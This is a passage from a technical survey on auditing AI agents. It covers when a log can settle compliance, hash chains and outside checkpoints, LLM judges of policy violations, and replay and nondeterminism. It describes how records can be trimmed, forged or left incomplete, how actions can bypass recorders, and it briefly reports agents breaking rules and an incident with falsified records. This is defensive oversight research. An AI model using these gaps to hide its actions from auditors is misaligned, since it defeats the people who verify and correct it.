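| Auditor | The permissions, the version of the policy and the approval |
| Employee who used the agent | What it sent, and what they can still correct |
| Customer whose details leaked | The disclosure, who authorised it, and how to complain |

Redaction lets an operator show an auditor only part of a record, but a dishonest operator could alter the record while claiming only to have blacked out names. Cryptographic commitments offer some protection, because an operator that has committed to the whole record can reveal chosen parts and prove that they match the original without revealing the rest.

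Retention limits are harder to check from outside. Several companies offer "zero data retention", a promise to delete each request after processing it. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points out that users have no evidence that the software deletes their requests. In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests sent under such a promise.

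All these compromises work only if somebody can use what they receive. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and documents about agents and found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37 of them, but a clear way for people to contest an action in only one. They studied public descriptions, so they may have missed procedures that companies don't publish.

### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a stated computation turned stated inputs into a stated result. Kroll and colleagues accept that this doesn't make the rule behind the computation a good one. The shop could commit to refusing every account less than a month old and then prove that it had done so 200 times without error. If most of those accounts belonged to people who had recently moved to the country, the rule would treat them badly, and the proofs would show only that the shop had applied it consistently.

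Kim's *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), a reply to Kroll and colleagues, argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code. A secret rule is also difficult to criticise. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* calls technical methods essential but no substitute for transparency law, which is meant to give the public a say in how government works. Kroll and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a regulator can approve the rule before the organisation commits to it. The proofs then show that the approved rule is the one in use. This works for a visa lottery, but most shops have no regulator to review their refund rules.

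A court can read the visa lottery's program, but a language model's committed "rule" is billions of weights. Proving that those weights produced an email shows which model wrote it, but not whether the email was allowed. Proving what the ordinary software around the model did would often be more useful. For example, the shop could commit to the checking program in Sterling's design and prove that each payment passed its tests, without revealing the balance or the customer. This should take far less computation than proving the model's work, but it would not help with rules that depend on what a message means.

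Proofs also cover only the computations that somebody submits. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, discusses this problem for a possible pause on AI training, in which companies would have to show that their chips run only approved models. Proofs about declared work would have to be combined with some way to detect undeclared work. Similarly, in an office, proofs about emails sent through the approved tool would not cover an email that a script sent directly. Like Sterling's theorems, the proofs also take their inputs as given, so they would still be valid if the harness had wrongly recorded an approval.

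## Whether an auditor can establish that every action was permitted

A cryptographic proof about an agent's work and an ordinary audit of its logs both depend on what was recorded. The auditor has to check each action against the admissible set A(h), the actions that the policy allowed at that point, but sees only a log of the history h. That log may omit a fact needed to determine whether the action was permitted.

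### Two runs with the same log

Let L(r) be the log that a run r leaves behind, and let D be the auditor's decision rule, which turns a log into a verdict. D is sound if it returns "comply" only for runs that complied and "violate" only for runs that broke the policy. Now suppose that r₁ complied, that r₂ did not, and that

L(r₁) = L(r₂).

D receives the same input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. "Comply" would be wrong for r₂, and "violate" would be wrong for r₁. A sound rule can therefore only return "undecidable". This holds regardless of how D works, so a cleverer auditor or a faster computer would have the same limit.

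Conversely, if no compliant run ever leaves the same log as a violating one, an auditor can in principle always decide correctly from the log whether the agent complied. This requirement is weaker than observability in control theory, because the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct the agent's whole state. Many different runs can share a log, as long as they are all compliant or all violating.

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play customers and provoke a simulated flight-booking agent into breaking its rules. In one conversation, the customer asked for a flight without giving a departure airport. The agent correctly asked for the missing airport, but it also called the search tool without one, which its rules forbade. A log of the conversation alone would look the same as the log of a compliant run.

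Tests of automated auditors can hide this limit if they report only how often faulty runs are flagged. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and had a 14-billion-parameter model judge the results. The judge was given only the customer's request and the final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was the same with and without the fault. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the corresponding correct runs at the same rate. When it was given every step and told to check each one, it separated the faulty runs from the correct ones perfectly.

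### When a field is missing

Nian and colleagues prove a related result about structural policies, the rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. If a policy requires a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, the policy is undecidable from that log. They acknowledge that this is not a deep result. It follows from their definition, under which a policy is decidable only if the log contains every required field.

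The definition makes sense because a permitted run and a forbidden one can leave the same log. Suppose the email tool needs prior approval and the log has no field for approvals. If the employee approved the email in one run, nobody approved it in another, and everything else was the same, the two logs would be identical.

It also shows where the proposition is too strict. The shop's refund agent needs a manager's approval only when a customer's total goes above $100. If the log shows a total of $80 but has no approval field, the agent complied regardless of what that field would have contained. A missing field makes a run undecidable only if some value of that field would have changed the verdict. Designers should still log approvals, since they can't know in advance that every refund will be small.

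An auditor can sometimes recover a missing field from other evidence. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that anyone with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. But they don't claim that it helps to check policies, and an auditor who knows which agent wrote the email still doesn't know whether anybody approved it.

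### Three verdicts on a claim about many actions

Operators usually make claims about all of an agent's actions, such as "a person approves every external email". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the approach of *Auditable Agents* to such claims. Before reading any records, the auditor must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails at this stage because it includes none of these details.

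The records contradict the claim that every action was permitted if they show that at least one covered action broke the policy. They support the claim if there is evidence that the records captured every covered action and that each one conformed. Otherwise, the auditor cannot decide whether the claim is true and should say which record is missing.

A single violation can refute the claim that every email was permitted, even if the agent sent 4,000 emails in March and the records of the other 3,999 have disappeared. The auditor has to establish that the remaining email is genuine and that this agent sent it. If the violation is that the email was sent without approval, the auditor also needs a complete list of approvals, because an approval missing from a partial list may still have been given.

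Supporting the claim that every action was permitted is much harder. Suppose the log contains 4,000 emails, all of which conform. In another possible history, the agent sent one more email without approval and its software did not log it. The log is the same in both histories, but the claim is false in the second, so a sound rule cannot return "supported" in either. Zhao proves this for any situation in which a violating action could have occurred without changing the independent records. The same applies to approvals that only the agent's software records, since it could have written the same entry when nobody had approved anything. The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the agent's software, such as the log of a mail server that every external email must pass through.

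These proofs use a simplified model in which the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and independent record-keepers are always accurate. A company has little reason to invent violations, but a faulty harness could log an email that was never sent, so confirming an apparent violation against a second record is safer. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because an email might bypass the mail server.

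Zhao leaves aside sampling, which lets financial auditors approve accounts without examining every transaction. An auditor of agents could sample too. If 300 external emails chosen at random from March all have approvals, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of that month's external emails lacked one. That supports the weaker claim that a person approves nearly every external email. The sample still has to come from a complete list.

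### The March email case

Zhao applies the three verdicts to an invented case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Its policy P-7 is more precise. Any email that leaves the firm with an attachment must be covered by a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.

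The auditor is checking whether every external email that the agent sent with an attachment in March 2026 met version 3 of P-7. The relevant records are the agent's log, the server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The case that every email complied has five parts, each with different evidence.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
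| B | For email tx-19, all three logs agree on the recipient and the file | This email complied |
| C | For email tx-23, the agent logged a confirmation, but a complete grant log has no matching grant | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For email tx-31, the agent's entry names no grant, and the grant log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | The fourth email is undecidable |

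In state A, the configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent. The agent could email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. In state B, the auditor can establish that one email was permitted, because the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient four seconds later. To support the March claim, the auditor would have to match every other delivery to an approval in the same way.

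The case depends on State C. On 6 March, the agent sent an attachment to a press address after a user's account had confirmed something in the chat interface. The agent's own software recorded the confirmation, which contains an account name and a time but no recipient or file. If the agent had asked "Shall I send the summary?", the user had said yes, and the agent had then attached the full contract, the log would contain the same confirmation. A grant, by contrast, is issued by a server outside the agent's control, and a grant for the summary would not match the contract's hash.

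Zhao cites a draft internet standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The requirement of a grant for every external email comes from P-7, not from the draft. If the policy required only a click, the missing grant would not be a violation. The verdict also does not show that the user didn't want to send the email. A person may well have approved it in the everyday sense, so the firm's original statement could be true even though the audited claim is false.

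In state D, the auditor would be wrong to report a violation, because the grant may have been in the part of the server's log that a storage migration destroyed. The auditor should report the loss separately, as a failure of record-keeping. In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its software didn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody can tell which without another record that identifies the sender.

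The case shows how the verdicts work but not how well auditors would apply them. Zhao did not test the method, but suggests doing so by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some fields or entries, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### Which rules a complete log can settle

Even if a log is complete and accurate, some rules are harder to check than others.

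| What the rule concerns | Example | What a complete log of one run can settle |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | Email only addresses inside the firm | Whether the agent complied |
| The order of actions | Make no outside request after opening customer records | Whether the agent complied |
| Something that must eventually happen | Answer every refund request | Nothing about an open request while the run continues |
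| The influence of secret information | Lawyers' files must not affect answers to sales staff | Often nothing |
| Meaning | Reveal nothing that identifies a customer | It depends on who reads the log |

Given a list of permissions, an auditor can check a rule about single actions one log entry at a time. To check a rule about the order of actions, the auditor also needs a log that records which came first. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example that a system may not write to the network at any point after reading a file. Similarly, if an agent may not contact an outside service after opening customer records, it breaks the rule by opening them at 10:01 and contacting the service at 10:04, but the same request at 09:58 would have been allowed. If the log gives both events the same time and doesn't number them, the auditor can't tell from it which came first.

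Mechanical checks can still give wrong results if the program misreads the log. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes an error in a program that labelled logs from *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The program paired tool calls with results by an identifier that most runs used more than once, so it matched some completed actions with unrelated results. Correcting this raised the count of violations of a $100 limit on charges and refunds from 64 to 79.

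Some rules require that something happen, and a log of an unfinished run may be unable to show that it hasn't. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, separate these from rules that forbid something. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. Their two definitions are:

A set of runs P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run has some continuation in P.

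"The agent never deletes a record without approval" is a safety property. Once the agent deletes a record without approval, nothing it does later can make the run compliant, and a finite log is enough to show the violation. "Every refund request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. If a customer has waited 90 days, the agent could still reply on day 91, so a log cannot show a violation until the operator has shut the agent down for good. Operators who want auditors to be able to check such a promise should set a deadline. "Every request gets an answer within 14 days" is a safety property, and a log can show by day 15 that the agent has broken it.

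Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain all runs except those that are in S but not in P. A run is then in both S and L exactly when it is in P. L is also a liveness property. If it were not, some finite beginning would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would be in S but not in P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S.

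An auditor can split any rule about single runs into a safety part, whose violation a finite log can show, and a liveness part, whose violation it can't. For example, a rule might require that an account stay frozen until the agent has checked the customer's identity, and that the agent eventually finish the check. The safety part forbids unfreezing the account early. The liveness part requires the check to end but sets no deadline, so an agent that keeps the account frozen for years has not yet broken it.

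### Rules that no single run can decide

Suppose an agent serves a firm's lawyers and its sales staff, and nothing in the lawyers' confidential files may affect what the sales staff see. A salesperson asks whether a certain company would make a good customer. The agent has a confidential file about that company in its context, and it says no. The log contains the file, the question and the answer, but to establish whether the file affected the answer, the auditor also needs to know what the agent would have said in another run if the file had been different.

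Clarkson and Schneider call rules of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of allowed runs, so an auditor can test each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, where a system is the set of all runs it could produce. Their main example is noninterference, a confidentiality rule under which what other users see must stay the same if everything that users with secret clearance did is removed. A rule that the average response time over all runs must be below one second is also a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

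Two runs can sometimes show a violation that one run cannot. For example, if the agent must behave deterministically as far as the sales staff can see, an auditor can show a violation with two runs in which the question is the same but the legal files and the answers differ. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule k-safety if any violation can be shown with at most k runs. They prove that checking such a rule is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side.

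For the auditor, this means replaying the sales question with another legal file and comparing the answers, over enough runs to account for random sampling. Matching answers don't rule out different answers with files that the auditor didn't try.

A new version of an agent needs a new check, even if it does only what the old version could do. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a rule that they must not depend on the secret. If engineers remove the first two options, the system always outputs the secret and breaks the rule, although each remaining run was possible before. This cannot happen with an ordinary property, which each run satisfies or breaks on its own, because removing runs from a compliant system leaves only compliant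 runs.

Operators can often avoid the difficulty by adopting a stricter rule that applies to each run separately. For example, they can forbid the agent to load any legal file, or any notes based on one, while it is answering the sales staff. An auditor can then check compliance from the log of what entered the context. The drawback is that the agent can't use those files even when doing so would reveal nothing.

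### Rules that depend on meaning

Checking a semantic policy, such as "reveal nothing that identifies the customer", requires reading what the agent wrote. People can't read every log of a busy service, so researchers have tested language models as judges. The results vary greatly with the policy and how it is presented to the judge.

The worst result comes from Mishra and colleagues, whose flight-booking agent had 20 rules. Fixed programs could check 16 of them, and a language model helped judge the other four, which included mentioning upgrades and not revealing internal price codes. Two people labelled 208 cases involving these four rules and disagreed about only one. The model agreed with them in 39.6% of cases. It reported violations in 77% of the cases, while the people found them in 20%, so a judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with the people about 80% of the time.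 The model had seemed reliable in an earlier check because it repeated its answer more than 90% of the time when asked again. Both annotators had helped write the paper and may have shared an understanding of the rules, so other annotators might agree with each other less often.

Language-model judges can also miss violations. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcripts of agent runs, including every tool call, and the source code of their own grading program. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program found by comparing tool calls with a list of forbidden actions, and its verdicts sometimes excused the agent's behaviour. When they added the audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Operators should therefore use ordinary programs to check structural rules, such as bans on particular actions, however capable the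 judge is.

An auditor's reliability also depends on the type of question. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, three people labelled 200 cases, which three language models also judged. The models agreed well with the people on whether an agent had read certain files or damaged its environment, but less well on whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log.

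A rule's wording can matter as much as the task. When *Write Once, Check Many* rephrased a rule on cancelling orders, one judge gave all 152 runs the same suspicion score. Its accuracy at ranking violations above compliant runs fell from 0.75 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The paper also excluded two of its own rules because their wording was ambiguous, a problem that a better judge wouldn't solve.

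The judges named in these studies date from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But no judge can make up for facts it doesn't have. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look harmless but break a rule because of a fact the agent can't see, such as an attribute of the person or document involved. A filter that looked only at content classified 68.8% of runs correctly, while a checker with access to the relevant facts reached 93.0%. An audit log would lack those facts, so the operator has to preserve them as they stood when the agent acted.

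Human labels also need checking. Wu and Gong reviewed 600 runs by hand and changed 32 of the original labels, or 5.3%. The original labels came from the design of each test case and did not always match what the agent did.

Some designers avoid the need for judgement by changing what the agent records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an insurance scheme that covers only rules with objective criteria. For one test, the scheme's designers gave the agent a tool that requests the user's permission and stores the answer as structured data, so a program no longer has to decide whether "sounds good, go ahead" counts as consent. This works because a request for permission has a definite answer to record. It would not work for deciding whether a paragraph identifies a customer, because that depends on what the paragraph's readers already know, which no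 tool can record in advance.

### Permitted actions that do harm

From a correct verdict, the auditor learns only whether the agent stayed within the written policy. The auditor compares the agent's actions with A(h), the set of actions that the policy allows. This set can differ from G(h), the set that the firm would have allowed if it had thought through every situation. An action in A(h) but not in G(h) passes the audit even though it does harm, and the audit also rejects harmless actions that are in G(h) but not in A(h).

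P-7 contains a gap of this kind. It covers only emails with attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential contract into the body of a message and send it to the press without a grant. The March claim would not include that email. The gap is easy to close once someone notices it, but the audit would not reveal it. Email tx-19 could also have done harm, because P-7 requires a person to approve the file but not to read it.

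Tools built to detect harm don't reliably detect policy violations. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4, Meta's filters for unsafe content, often classified runs with clear policy violations as safe. These filters aren't designed to catch violations that involve no dangerous content, such as a refund that lacks approval.

A clean record may also mean that the agent never faced the situation the rule covers. In the main tests by Mishra and colleagues, the booking agent ran 1,222 searches for their three trained auditors but made only seven bookings and cancelled nothing. One auditor kept asking for eight seats to test the passenger limit. The agent never tried to book them, so it complied with the limit, but the tests didn't show whether it would have enforced it.

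Harm can also build up over a series of permitted actions. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across all its runs. Any single share reveals nothing, so a run that outputs one looks harmless. An agent could leak personal details in a similar way. Suppose the shop's assistant may tell a caller a customer's postcode, date of birth or employer, but only one per call. Somebody who calls three times can learn all three and may be able to identify the customer.

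The shop could add a rule that no caller may learn all three details over any number of calls. This is a k-safety rule with k = 3, so to show that the agent broke it, an auditor may need the logs of three calls and a way to recognise the same caller. If the shop deletes its logs after six months and the caller waits seven months between calls, the auditor will never have more than one of the three logs, and that log will show a permitted answer.

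## Whether the record itself can be trusted

An auditor usually gets the refund agent's log from the shop, which keeps it on its own server. Someone who wanted to hide an unapproved refund could change the amount, delete the entry or stop the software from writing it. Cryptography can expose changes to existing entries, but it is much less useful for detecting events that nobody recorded.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

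In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash (a numerical fingerprint that changes if the text does) from the entry's content and the hash of the entry before it. Real systems often use a function called SHA-256, whose results can be 78 digits long, but a much simpler rule shows the principle. Suppose the refund agent pays three customers, and the hash of each entry is

(10 × previous hash + amount in dollars) mod 97,

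with 0 as the previous hash for the first entry.

| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | (10 × 0 + 80) mod 97 | 80 |
| 2 | $150 | (10 × 80 + 150) mod 97 | 77 |
| 3 | $40 | (10 × 77 + 40) mod 97 | 34 |

The $150 refund needed a manager's approval and didn't have it, so someone changes the amount to $90. An auditor who repeats the calculation for entry 2 now gets 17, but the log contains 77. The forger could replace the 77 with 17, but then the hash of entry 3 should be 16 instead of 34. (With numbers this small, the forger could also pick an amount that still gives 77, such as $53. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

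Hiding the change therefore means recomputing every later hash, which takes a computer very little time. The forged log, with the hashes 80, 17 and 16, is as consistent as the original, so the chain helps only if the auditor has a reliable copy of the original's last hash.

A digital signature provides some protection. The shop signs the hash, 34, with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't sign the forged hash, 16, but the shop can sign any hash. If the shop deletes entries 2 and 3 and signs the new hash, 80, the auditor receives a log with one refund, a correct hash and a valid signature.

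To detect this, somebody outside the shop has to hold a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries.

| Change to the log | Chain alone | Chain signed by the shop | Outside checkpoint: 3 entries, hash 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits only the amount in entry 2 | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| An intruder edits entry 2 and recomputes the hashes | Missed | Detected | Detected |
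| The shop does the same and signs again | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The shop deletes entries 2 and 3 and signs again | Missed | Missed | Detected |

A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when somebody took it. One taken after the first refund (1 entry, hash 80) would match both of the shop's forgeries. *CATP* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions on a local machine, includes a test of this limit on a log of 600 entries, with checkpoints after entries 200 and 400. The log still passed its own verification when cut to 550 entries and when cut to 350. The checkpoint at 400 exposes the cut to 350, but no checkpoint covers the 50 entries missing from the 550-entry log. The software prepares checkpoints but doesn't publish them on a schedule, so the operator has to arrange publication. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) specifies a checkpoint for every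 iteration of the agent's loop, which leaves at most one iteration unprotected.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Their gate, Aegis, reaches the top level. But a log would also reach that level if its owner trimmed it and signed it again, so the scale would be more useful with a fifth level for outside checkpoints.

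### Integrity and completeness

All these methods protect a log's integrity (nobody has altered an entry since it was written) but not its completeness (every relevant event has an entry). If the agent makes a fourth refund and the harness doesn't log it, the chain still runs from entry 1 to entry 3 without a gap. Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and even independent checkpoints of an operator's own entries can't establish that every action was permitted, because leaving out a forbidden action changes none of them.

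Zhao also cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. This is expected of the hash chain, since the software computes each hash from whatever the harness writes, true or false. The outside log's result applies only to events it could observe.

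The party that acts should not be the only one that writes the record, mainly because that record may be false. The operator may have a motive to hide a violation, but the record can also be wrong when the operator is honest. A bug that makes the harness send a payment twice may also make it log only one payment, and an attacker who takes over an agent with a shell may be able to edit the harness's files. An incident involving AI agents in July 2026 included falsified records.

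Companies handle the same problem in bookkeeping by checking their accounts against the bank's statement. The shop's auditor could check the agent's log against the payment processor's list of refunds, much as the mail gateway's log showed a fourth email in Zhao's March case. The drawback is that each additional record-keeper is another party holding data about the shop's customers.

### Two recorders built against different adversaries

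Two systems published in 2026 use similar cryptography to protect agent logs from different people. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that someone who runs agents on a personal computer, where no provider keeps a central log, is entitled to a complete and verifiable history of what the agents did. In Zhang's system, PunkGo, agents submit their actions to a small trusted program, the kernel, which checks their permissions and writes the log. An agent can't change an entry through the kernel. But someone with administrator access to the computer could stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild all the hashes, and PunkGo has no defence against this.

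*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) includes a scenario in which one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, the task causes harm, and neither company trusts the other's log. The recorder groups events into batches and publishes one 32-byte hash per batch on a public blockchain. The hash serves as an outside checkpoint, and the companies don't have to agree beforehand on who should hold it.

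Both systems use Merkle trees, which combine the hashes of entries in pairs, then combine the results the same way until one hash remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator only has to show the auditor about one hash from each level of the tree, not the other entries. For a log of 10,000 entries, that is 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

| | Zhang | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
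| Distrusts | Agents, outside tools and the network | The operator, and anyone who takes over its computer |
| Relies on | The kernel, the hardware and the computer's administrator | A public blockchain or another copy outside that computer |
| Guarantees | An entry for every submitted action that passes the permission and budget checks | Detection of changes to entries written before a takeover |
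| Doesn't cover | Rejected attempts, and actions that agents don't submit | Events that never reach the recorder, and entries written after a takeover |
| Median time per entry | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds | About 0.05 milliseconds |
| Other measurements | About 400 actions per second | 512 bytes per event, and $2.30 to publish hashes for 100,000 events |

Zhang's claim to completeness covers only permitted actions that the agent reports. The agent runs each command itself and reports the result to the kernel, which checks the report's format but not its truth. If the agent runs a command and reports nothing, the log has no entry for it. The kernel also leaves out attempts that it rejects. In Zhang's test of 20 actions, it logged the 15 permitted ones but not the five forbidden ones. In the case of the leaked email, the log would omit the blocked first attempt, which an auditor needs to know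 about. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system.

Their tests also show what each layer of protection adds. When they tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, the hash chain alone exposed nine of the edits. It missed the edit to the last event because each event's hash is stored only in the next event, and the last event has none after it. The Merkle trees exposed that edit too. Only publication on the blockchain exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent logs and shows them to different people. These results come from synthetic events, although the researchers also measured the recorder's speed on 38 events from five real coding runs.

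Publishing more often costs more but leaves fewer recent events unprotected. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of events unprotected. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds but raise the cost for 100,000 events from $2.30 to $22.95. These prices are for a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Publishing batches of 100 on Ethereum itself would cost $6,885.

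The recording times aren't directly comparable, because Zhang's figure includes checking permissions, but neither delay would slow an agent noticeably. Both papers suggest trusted hardware as a future improvement, which would make it harder for an administrator to tamper with PunkGo and for an operator to route actions around the flight recorder.

### Replaying a run

An auditor who has the weights can also test a record by running the model on it again. Replay serves two purposes. It shows whether the model would have written the recorded text, and it regenerates the activations, so the operator doesn't have to store them. An exact replay requires the operator to fix four things:

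| What must stay the same | What the operator has to keep |
|---|---|
| Weights | The exact model version, including its number format |
| Inputs | The complete context, with the system prompt and every tool result |
| Sampling | The temperature, any filters on unlikely tokens, and the seed that generates the random numbers |
| Numerical behaviour | The type of chip and the software that determines the order of additions |

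The software around an agent may contain further hidden state. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps for testing agents. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs gave the same printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the additional runs had differed only in what they printed, but in one pair of replays the same call returned the same response and changed the database differently, which a log of calls and responses would not have shown.

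Like Nakajima's software, the replay tool in *Chronicle* (2026) avoids these problems by returning the recorded responses instead of running the model. It reproduced six recorded failures identically in each of 20 repetitions. Developers can then change one component and see whether the failure disappears. But the tool doesn't check the recorded responses, so it can't detect whether somebody has edited them.

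Running the outside tools again may also mislead. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that calling a tool after its data has changed tests something different from running the agent on the tool's original response.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

A model may write something different even with the same weights, inputs and settings. One cause is random sampling, which an operator can eliminate by setting the temperature to zero, so that the server always chooses the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, showed that answers can still vary at that setting. The company asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after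 which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers had assumed, that the order of additions varies because the parallel parts of a chip finish at unpredictable times.

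The order varies because the software splits up long sums differently depending on how many requests the server is processing together. The company fixed this with code that splits the sums in the same way regardless of the load. For a sum over 1,000 tokens, the code always uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary software might use four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different number at another. With this code, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the company had done little to optimise the code.

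Small differences matter because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two runs nearly always agree on the next token while their texts are identical, but the texts diverge after the first mismatch. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, compare this divergence to chaotic systems in physics. When they slightly changed the numbers that represent a prompt, the model's internal states moved apart in sudden jumps. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reasoning models are especially prone to divergence because a rounding difference early in a chain of thought can change the rest of it.

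*LLM-42* also proposes a fix that keeps the fast software. The server generates tokens at full speed, checks them with a slower deterministic pass, and rolls back if it finds a mismatch. The user sees only tokens that have passed the check.

Different chips can also give different results for the same computation. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia's H100 chip in which every hash of the prompt, scores and tokens matched. On the older A100, the scores differed by about one part in ten million. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001, for which Nvidia's L40S gets 0 and its A100 gets 0.0020.

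Badash and colleagues worked out how several Nvidia chips order and round such sums, then wrote a program that imitates the chips on an ordinary processor. It exactly reproduced every matrix multiplication in their tests, including some with 4,096 rows and columns. An auditor who knows which chip the operator used could therefore check the multiplications without owning that chip. Replaying a whole model exactly would also require reproducing its other operations and the order in which the software ran them.

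Developers can also replay training exactly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose entire training run anyone can check step by step on consumer hardware. The method made matrix multiplication several times slower than with standard software.

### Checking a replay that doesn't match exactly

Most services don't control their arithmetic this closely, so auditors need a test that tolerates rounding differences. *DiFR* provides one in which the provider and the auditor share the sampling seed. The auditor runs the recorded text through a trusted copy of the model and calculates which token that copy would have chosen at each position. One mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons, because the auditor always continues from the recorded text. This pass is faster than generating the text was, because the model can process many tokens at once.

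More than 98% of the tokens match. When one doesn't, the auditor measures how far the recorded token's score fell below that of the highest-scoring token. Rounding usually produces small gaps, while a different model or setting produces more and larger ones.

The method could tell almost perfectly from 300 tokens whether a provider had secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits each, which saves money but can lower quality. Two tokens were enough if the provider also supplied short fingerprints of the activations. The tests used models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. The basic score couldn't reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 in the largest model when the honest runs came from several types of chip. Matching the provider's hardware and software solved this.

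A dishonest provider could pass an activation fingerprint check by writing any text it liked, running the correct model on that text and submitting the resulting fingerprints. The fingerprints show that the model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

Tolerating mismatches could let some forgeries in an agent's log go undetected. Suppose the shop changes $150 to $90 in the recorded tool call. If the model scored 150 far above 90, the replay will show a large gap at that position. But DiFR averages its scores over many tokens, so an auditor who looks only at the average could miss a single altered number in a long run, which an exact replay would expose.

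Even a perfect match can't show that a run took place. The shop could invent a customer's complaint, run the real model on it and log the result, and every token would match. The auditor needs independent evidence of the model's input, such as the mail server's copy of the complaint.

Replay also requires access to the weights, which providers of hosted models rarely give to outsiders. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) suggests that clients rerun parts of the computation inside trusted hardware. Matching hashes show that nobody has tampered with the recorded data, and a numerical tolerance allows for rounding. This method takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it helps only if the provider still has the version of the model that the agent used.

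### What an auditor can recover without logs

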